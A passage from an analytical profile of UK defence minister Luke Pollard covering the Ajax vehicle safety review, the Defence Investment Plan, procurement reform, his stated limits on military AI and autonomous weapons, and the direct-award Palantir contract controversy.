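The ministerial review led to the firmest action, on 22 January 2026, when Pollard withdrew the initial operating capability he had announced eleven weeks earlier. He also told MPs that the programme's senior responsible owner, the official answerable for delivering it, was no longer in the post. *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) quotes his finding that briefings "did not reflect the full breadth" of the risks. According to UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*, ministers had not heard about known safety concerns before they declared the vehicle safe. Pollard let trials resume when he withdrew the operating capability.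 In February he told an MP who had asked that he still expected the whole fleet to reach full operating capability by the end of 2029 (Pollard, 2026, *Ajax Vehicles*).

Pollard (2026) reported on 28 April that noise and vibration during the exercise had been below the legal limits. The Army's investigators blamed a combination of factors, including wrongly tensioned tracks, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, cold, poor air inside the vehicle, and differences in the crews' training and experience. The 51-member expert panel agreed that Ajax was safe if crews operated and maintained it correctly. The November letter may therefore have been right about a well-kept vehicle in a test, but it was a poor guide to vehicles with missing bolts and tired crews, which the Army would have to expect on operations.

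Pollard chose to fix Ajax. In April he allowed the MOD to start accepting vehicles from the factory again, though he kept the 23 from the exercise away from soldiers. Trials would restart with a few closely maintained vehicles, and improved air filters, heating and electrical power would follow. He also addressed one of the old system's failings by splitting responsibility for operating the vehicles from responsibility for maintaining them, with a named person for each, so that a commander keen to proceed with an exercise could not overrule the people who thought a vehicle unfit. He said in his statement of 14 July, *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), that the strategic case for the vehicle still stood. By September the MOD had accepted 227 of the 589 vehicles, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *Βρετανικό τεθωρακισμένο Ajax*.

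It therefore kept taking delivery while Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority, was still working out how the November declaration had happened. He reported on 30 November 2026. Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, quotes his conclusion that the vehicle's quality had been "well short of what would have been required for deployment on actual operations". According to Simcock, Pollard had taken an "unusual step" in asking five senior figures for reassurance the day before the declaration, and their reassurance was false. But he found no evidence that they had knowingly hidden anything from ministers. He blamed excessive optimism, poor communication and a failure to listen to soldiers. He wrote that many of Sheldon's findings from 2023 still applied, even though every senior leader on the programme had changed since.

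That supports Pollard's account of what officials told him. It also suggests that removing one official addresses only a small part of the problem, which Pollard acknowledged when he said the department had begun wider work on its culture. General Dynamics now reports to his office on quality every 30 days, and the Army has resumed limited training.

On the same day Pollard added £2.2 billion to the budget, bringing the total to £8.5 billion, according to *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* (Lynch, 2026). He had told MPs in December 2025 that the "entire" programme cost £6.3 billion and that the price had not changed since 2014. In April he had said that his improvements would fit within the existing budget. He now said that most of the new money would pay to maintain and operate the vehicles, which the MOD had "always planned and provisioned".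 If so, the £6.3 billion was never the cost of the entire programme. The rest will pay for improvements, provided they pass their trials. These include an automatic device for keeping the tracks at the right tension, as incorrect tension was one of the faults Army investigators had found.

### The Defence Investment Plan and two resignations

Many of Pollard's promises to industry depended on the DIP. In September 2025 he told both the Commons and the companies at DSEI that it would come out later that year. In February 2026 he told the Defence Committee to expect a full update in "early 2026", according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter dated 11th February from the Minister for Defence Readiness and Investment* (2026), and officials were still reviewing what to buy for the Army. The plan had still not appeared when a committee of MPs reported on the MOD on 7 June. According to Beyond the Vote's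 (2026) summary of that report, the delay had held up modernisation, let suppliers' prices rise and damaged the department's credibility with industry, especially small companies. Pollard had promised those companies a clear view of future orders so that they could invest.

The main obstacle was money, because the government had accepted the whole Strategic Defence Review before working out what it could afford. On 11 June Healey resigned as Defence Secretary over the plan's funding, and so did Al Carns, who had followed Pollard as armed forces minister. Pollard stayed, which committed him to defending a settlement that both men had found unacceptable. His own programmes also depended on the plan for funding.

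The government published the plan that month, with funding of £298 billion over four years, or about £74.5 billion a year. Whether the resignations led to more money depends on how this total compares with the sum Healey had turned down. The Public Accounts Committee (2026), which examines government spending, took evidence on the plan on 16 July, and its chair began by recalling that the plan had been due the previous autumn.

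In November Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative shadow defence minister, said the plan had not accounted for the extra £2.2 billion for Ajax, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Pollard's statement that the MOD had always provisioned for most of that money. The MOD should be able to point to the money in its plans if Pollard is right, but if Obese-Jecty is right, it will need a larger budget or have to take money from other programmes.

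### Under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, reappointed Pollard on 21 July 2026, with Wes Streeting as Defence Secretary. Pollard kept his rank and his brief, and his listed responsibilities now include acting as Deputy Defence Secretary. With Healey and Carns gone, he was one of the few ministers left in the team who had worked on defence since the 2024 election.

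Pollard's reform of procurement was still unfinished at the end of 2026. The MOD had appointed Rupert Pearce as permanent National Armaments Director, at a salary that the Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp put at £600,000. Jopp asked whether Pearce had "carte blanche" to change the system. Pollard said Pearce had a clear mandate and had made impressive changes within weeks. One reform came out of Ajax, where, according to Pollard, new support arrangements reward the contractor, General Dynamics, for keeping vehicles reliable instead of just keeping spare parts in stock, which the MOD had not done before with land equipment. If the terms are tight enough, General Dynamics will lose money when vehicles break down. The targets Pollard set at DSEI will take longer to judge, because a procurement that began in September 2025 and was meant to take two years would not finish until late 2027.

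In the last week of November, the MOD offered £45 million in grants to rebuild explosives plants, which closely fits Pollard's argument about factories. Two days later it gave the American shipbuilder HII the largest contract for uncrewed systems in the company's history, according to Fox and Lion's headlines. The offset policy was meant for such purchases, where the MOD buys abroad and wants work for British firms in return.

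Pollard is also responsible for the Defence Readiness Bill, which the Strategic Defence Review recommended so that the government could mobilise industry and reservists if a crisis moved towards war. Extra orders can persuade a company to build a second production line, but the government needs a law to make it put military work first in an emergency. The bill was still on his list of things to deliver.

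## Military AI, drones and autonomous weapons: what he has said and defended

*Minister of State (Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry)* also lists "AI capability and industry" among Pollard's duties, though it is unclear when he took this on. He answered MPs' questions about AI as armed forces minister in May 2025, but ministers answer for the whole department, so AI may not have been his responsibility then. In opposition he campaigned on ships, submarines and pay, and his known statements on drones and AI all date from his time in office. He has made no known public statement on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or on the risk of people losing control of AI.

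### The case for autonomy

An uncrewed aircraft or boat has nobody aboard, though a person may steer it remotely. An autonomous one does at least part of its job without anyone steering. Pollard made his main case for both in July 2025, at a conference of air force chiefs in London. Pollard (2025), in *Minister for the Armed Forces speech at Global Air & Space Chiefs'*, said that "every single unit across every single service" would move to a mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems, as the Strategic Defence Review had planned. He contrasted this with setting up a few specialist drone units at the edge of the forces. The plan would change how people trained and fought as well as what the MOD bought.

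His example was StormShroud, a drone that flies with fighter jets and disrupts enemy radar, making the jets more likely to survive. It also frees people for other work. The review's "targeting web", a shared network for passing on targets, would get £1 billion. Pollard argued that Britain's adversaries were doing the same things and that the advantage would go to whoever adapted first. He also thought this could sound "a little bit like science fiction" to his voters in Plymouth, and that ministers would win more support by talking about systems that already existed.

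Singsit (2026) reported in *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment* that the Defence Investment Plan put £5 billion into drones and autonomous systems over four years. The government had previously announced £4 billion. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by Drone Wars UK, a group critical of armed drones, lists more than £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for the targeting web.

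Pollard returned to the air chiefs' conference in July 2026 and named a new autonomous jet, Storm Fighter (*Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP keynote speech*). British companies are to develop it to fly with the RAF's Typhoons and F-35s, and later with Tempest, the crewed fighter from the Global Combat Air Programme. He said it would act as both "guardian angel and an attack dog" for those aircraft. He left it unclear whether the £5 billion would pay for Storm Fighter, because he mentioned autonomous jets straight after giving the figure but later described Storm Fighter as an investment "alongside the £5 billion".

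In the same speech he rejected replacing crewed aircraft altogether, a lesson some people had drawn from Ukraine, where cheap drones now cause most of the casualties. Pollard replied that "the UK is not Ukraine". It has no land border with Russia, it belongs to NATO, and it has interests around the world that it can protect only with combat jets and long-range weapons. The plan budgets £8.6 billion for designing and testing Tempest over the same four years, far more than it does for all drones.

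His argument gives good reason to doubt that small battlefield drones would be enough for Britain, but it does not show that the country can afford both a new crewed fighter and a fleet of autonomous jets. Ben Obese-Jecty, a former infantry officer, had said in September 2025 that it could not afford both, and pointed out that the government's projects authority had rated the combined programme red.

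Pollard has promoted the Royal Navy's plan for a "hybrid navy" of crewed ships and uncrewed craft. In *Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP's speech at ISPC*, Pollard (2026) announced an agreement in November with the Southampton company Ocean Infinity for Atlantic Net. This network of sensors, sonar and autonomous craft will cover the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the UK, through which Russian submarines reach the Atlantic. AI will search the data for submarines that are hard to detect, and warships will use the results to protect undersea cables and energy links. He said the agreement "opens the door" to an initial £90 million and that the network would begin operating in 2027. As Pollard described it, Atlantic Net finds submarines and the Navy carries out any attack, so it raises fewer questions about human control than an armed drone does.

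### The complaint about three drones

Opposition MPs made the simpler complaint that the forces had hardly any new drones. In a Commons debate on 3 September 2025, the Conservative Peter Fortune said the government had bought only three for the British forces since the election. Britain had by then sent Ukraine about 70,000. Hansard's *Use of Drones in Defence* (2025) records Cartlidge saying that the figure of three came from a written answer. Healey had told Cartlidge that it was a specific answer to a specific question.

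Al Carns replied for the government, three days before Pollard took over procurement. He did not dispute the number, but said that a drone at the front goes out of date within six weeks, so a ten-year contract would leave the forces with the wrong ones. He said the government would more than double spending on autonomous systems during the Parliament and open a centre of expertise to help the services buy drones that worked together. Cartlidge had already suggested getting round the problem of drones going out of date by placing a modest order with British companies for training, so that soldiers would learn how to use drones and the companies would learn what soldiers needed. Carns accepted that training and software could outlast any particular drone, which weakened his case for waiting.

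There was some progress a year later, when the Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (2026) announced new surveillance drones for soldiers. But in November 2026 Carns, who had resigned from government over defence funding, warned that Britain was falling dangerously behind in making military drones, according to PoliticsHome's *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns* (2026). His resignation gave him a reason to criticise the government, but he had also worked on its drone plans and pushed for the original £4 billion. Pollard's £5 billion is a four-year budget, so it does not address a complaint about how many drones British factories are making now.

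### The limits he has stated

Pollard has set out the limits on military AI mostly in short replies to MPs. In May 2025 an MP asked whether the MOD had used AI to support routine nuclear operations or nuclear policy. Pollard (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons*, did not say, declining to give details on security grounds, but promised to keep "human political control of our nuclear weapons" whatever use the MOD made of AI. Asked in February 2026 about safeguards for AI in the nuclear deterrent, Pollard (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons*, gave the same answer word for word. The promise covers the decision to fire but leaves room for AI in maintenance, planning or the analysis of warnings, and a prime minister might rely on that analysis when deciding.

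In June 2025 an MP asked whether the regulations on autonomous weapons were adequate. According to Hansard, Pollard said that Britain would always comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and, among other things, requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians. The MP noted that the Strategic Defence Review predicted Britain's competitors would ignore common ethical standards. Pollard said that Britain would keep to its own standards and was discussing lethal autonomy at the UN. He did not say whether the existing regulations were adequate.

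In October, Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, pointed to JSP 936, the MOD's internal rulebook on dependable AI. It requires every project that uses AI to address safety, ethical and legal questions, following five principles the department published in June 2022. The principles concern the effect on people, human responsibility, understanding of the system, bias and harm, and reliability.

An MP then asked about AI in targeting, the process of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and choosing how. Pollard (2026) replied in *Defence* in February 2026 that AI could make several stages of this process faster, more accurate and more consistent. He said people would have to remain involved, and that responsibility for using force "cannot be delegated to machines". He did not say how long an officer should have to check a target suggested by software, or what happens if the officer comes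 to approve nearly every target it suggests.

Pollard made his firmest statement on 23 April 2026, after an MP asked whether the MOD could legally require AI companies under contract to carry out fully autonomous killing or mass surveillance. Pollard (2026), in *Armed Forces*, replied that the department did not compel companies to do anything outside their contracts, but he did not say what a contract could require. He said the MOD carried out only lawful and proportionate surveillance and "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities that operate without "context appropriate human involvement".

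### What "context-appropriate human involvement" allows

The phrase is the MOD's test for weapons that can identify, select and attack targets. It requires human involvement that suits the weapon and the circumstances, but a person does not have to approve every shot.

In the 2025 drones debate, Cartlidge gave the useful example of Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that some British warships carry for defence against missiles and aircraft. Once the crew switches it on, it fires at anything that fits certain parameters, without anyone pressing a button. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each shot would probably be too late. People are involved earlier, when they design and test the gun, set the parameters and decide to switch it on. The crew can also switch it off. That may well be enough for a ship under attack in open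 sea, but the same gun left running unattended near a busy airport would probably fail the test.

So the test rules out some uses of a weapon as well as some weapons, and it is more practical than a rule that a person must always fire the weapon. Its weakness is that the MOD judges what is appropriate. Phalanx is a fairly easy case because it protects one ship for a short time, mostly against objects that no civilian would be flying. MPs in the same debate discussed a harder case, a drone that uses AI to stay locked on to its target after the enemy jams its radio link. Obese-Jecty worried that such a drone might switch to a different target, with nobody able to stop it. Pollard's answers do not settle whether it is enough for a person to choose the first target, or whether someone must also be able to call the drone back.

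Most of this policy predates Pollard. In 2023 the former cabinet minister Theresa Villiers asked Cartlidge, then procurement minister, to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control. In his reply, quoted in Forces News' *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems*, he would not rule out AI in weapons but said there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in those that "identify, select and attack targets". He added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". Pollard's "explicitly rules out" sounds firmer than "no intention", but he applies the same test. The five principles also date from the Conservative government. Pollard has kept the limits much the same and has chiefly added enthusiasm for using the technology widely.

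### The Palantir contract

Pollard's longest public defence of military AI was about the choice of Palantir as a supplier. The American company's software combines and analyses data from separate systems, and the MOD uses it every day to support operations. The Conservatives signed a three-year agreement with Palantir in 2022. In September 2025 the MOD announced a non-binding partnership, which the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* said could be worth up to £750 million over five years. On 30 December the MOD signed a new contract with Palantir without competition. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists its value as £240.6 million for the three years from April 2026, about three times that of the previous agreement.

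The contract became a scandal because of Peter Mandelson, whom Starmer had sacked as ambassador to Washington over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Mandelson had co-founded and held shares in Global Counsel, a lobbying firm that worked for Palantir. According to The Week's *Palantir's growing influence on the British state*, Mandelson helped arrange Starmer's visit to Palantir's Washington showroom in February 2025 and went with him. Starmer met the company's chief executive, Alex Karp, there.

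On 10 February 2026 Cartlidge raised the matter in the Commons with an urgent question, which a minister has to answer the same day. Pollard had just spent three days in Saudi Arabia. Parallel Parliament records the exchange, in which Labour MPs were among Pollard's harshest critics and Clive Lewis said the deal "stinks".

Several MPs asked why there had been no competition. Pollard said the Procurement Act 2023 allowed a direct award, that the contract covered existing services and that there was a "robust technical justification" for using Palantir. His later written answers, reported in UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*, gave two legal grounds: that, for technical reasons, only Palantir could supply what the MOD needed, and that the new software had to be compatible with what the MOD already had. He also said the MOD had to avoid a break in critical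 capabilities, according to Parallel Parliament.

The compatibility argument may be sound in law, but it shows how the first contract made the second hard to avoid. According to Hansard, a peer told the Lords that British companies were understood to be interested in bidding. A competition would have tested whether any of them could do the work. Hansard's *Palantir* records that in June 2026 a minister told peers that officials had described Palantir as the only available platform.

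Pollard said repeatedly that Mandelson had "no influence" on the award and that the decision had been Healey's alone. The Conservative Julian Smith replied that MPs were asking about the months before the decision, when Mandelson was looking for deals to announce during President Trump's state visit. Pollard said that ambassadors normally did this. Pollard (2026), in *Palantir*, later confirmed that the contract had gone through the required approvals at the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the technology department. Other departments therefore had a chance to object, though Healey could still have been the only minister to choose Palantir.

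Two MPs asked for an exit strategy in case the MOD wanted to change supplier. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that the department had said in its own notice that "only Palantir" could run the service and that switching would be expensive. Pollard said he took dependence on one supplier "very seriously", kept all contracts under review and wanted more British AI companies in defence. He also pointed to the MOD's new office for small firms, which might give the MOD more choice in future but is not a plan for leaving Palantir.

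He was clearer about data. The Liberal Democrat Calum Miller feared that information might reach the White House. Pollard said the data stayed in the UK under MOD control, and that the contract stopped Palantir from changing this without the department's consent. UK Defence Journal's *UK says military data remains sovereign under Palantir deal* adds a written assurance that the MOD could share the data with other suppliers. This safeguard would make it easier to change supplier, but the MOD could still struggle to use its own data if it lost the software.

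Other MPs objected to Palantir itself, especially its work for the Israeli military. Pollard did not discuss the allegations, but said that Palantir's services kept British troops safe and that the United States was Britain's closest defence partner. When Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, quoted Karp saying that Palantir sometimes helped to kill enemies, Pollard answered that defence did include "killing our adversaries at times". He added that he owned no Palantir shares.

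### What he left unanswered, and what came out later

Pollard would not say whether anyone had taken minutes of the Washington meeting, or whether Starmer had known that Palantir was a client of Mandelson's firm. He said Downing Street would have to answer. Two weeks later an MP complained that the Cabinet Office had confirmed in October 2025 that there were no minutes (Hansard, *Point of Order*, 2026). Pollard may not have known this, but somebody should have told him before he faced questions.

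His written answers were not much more helpful. Asked whether Healey had received advice from Mandelson or Global Counsel, Pollard (2026), in *Palantir*, referred to the government's contract registers, which could not have answered the question. He also put off a question about Healey's discussions with Mandelson, according to Parallel Parliament. In April Pollard (2026), in *Palantir*, finally said that the MOD knew of no communications from Mandelson about the contract. In September the Ministry of Defence said in *Global Counsel* (2026) that its available records showed no "formal correspondence" with the firm while Mandelson was ambassador.

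Government files released in June 2026 showed that Mandelson had promoted Palantir's interests more widely. Jukes (2026), in *'My Personal Pride and Joy'*, reported that Mandelson regarded a £750 million MOD deal with the company as his landmark achievement. In July 2025 he had asked Starmer's aides whether the prime minister would like to meet Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder. The £750 million matches the September partnership. Pollard's denials covered the December contract, but he had told MPs that the MOD negotiated the partnership "as part of the development of" that contract. Healey's briefing for the meeting where he announced the partnership also mentioned the coming contract, although the two sides did not discuss it there, according to Parallel Parliament. This makes Pollard's denial narrower than it sounded, but it does not prove that Mandelson influenced the award.

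Amin and Geoghegan (2026) later used freedom of information requests to show, in *Revealed*, that Palantir had led a review of how the MOD buys software. In September 2025, the MOD had asked Palantir and five other members of an industry council for ideas. Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, presented the results to Pollard and senior officials in February 2026, the month of the urgent question. The review made 35 recommendations, including less paperwork and letting the MOD expand "proven contracts without new competitions". The MOD rejected only one outright. Pollard had not mentioned the review in the Commons on 10 February.

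He had publicly invited companies to tell him which rules slowed them down, so it was natural for him to listen to suppliers. Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption compared the review to asking "the fox to design the chicken house". Simpler paperwork could help small firms as much as large ones, but expanding contracts without competition mainly helps companies that already have them, such as Palantir, which had just received one of the largest.

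Pollard had also told MPs that the MOD published its procurement decisions "in the usual transparent way". The Procurement Act gives departments 90 days to publish a contract or say why they are withholding it. That deadline had not passed when he spoke, but the MOD then missed it by more than six months. Amin (2026) reported in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* that an official blamed an "admin error". The department promised in early November to publish a redacted copy "imminently", but had not done so by 12 November.
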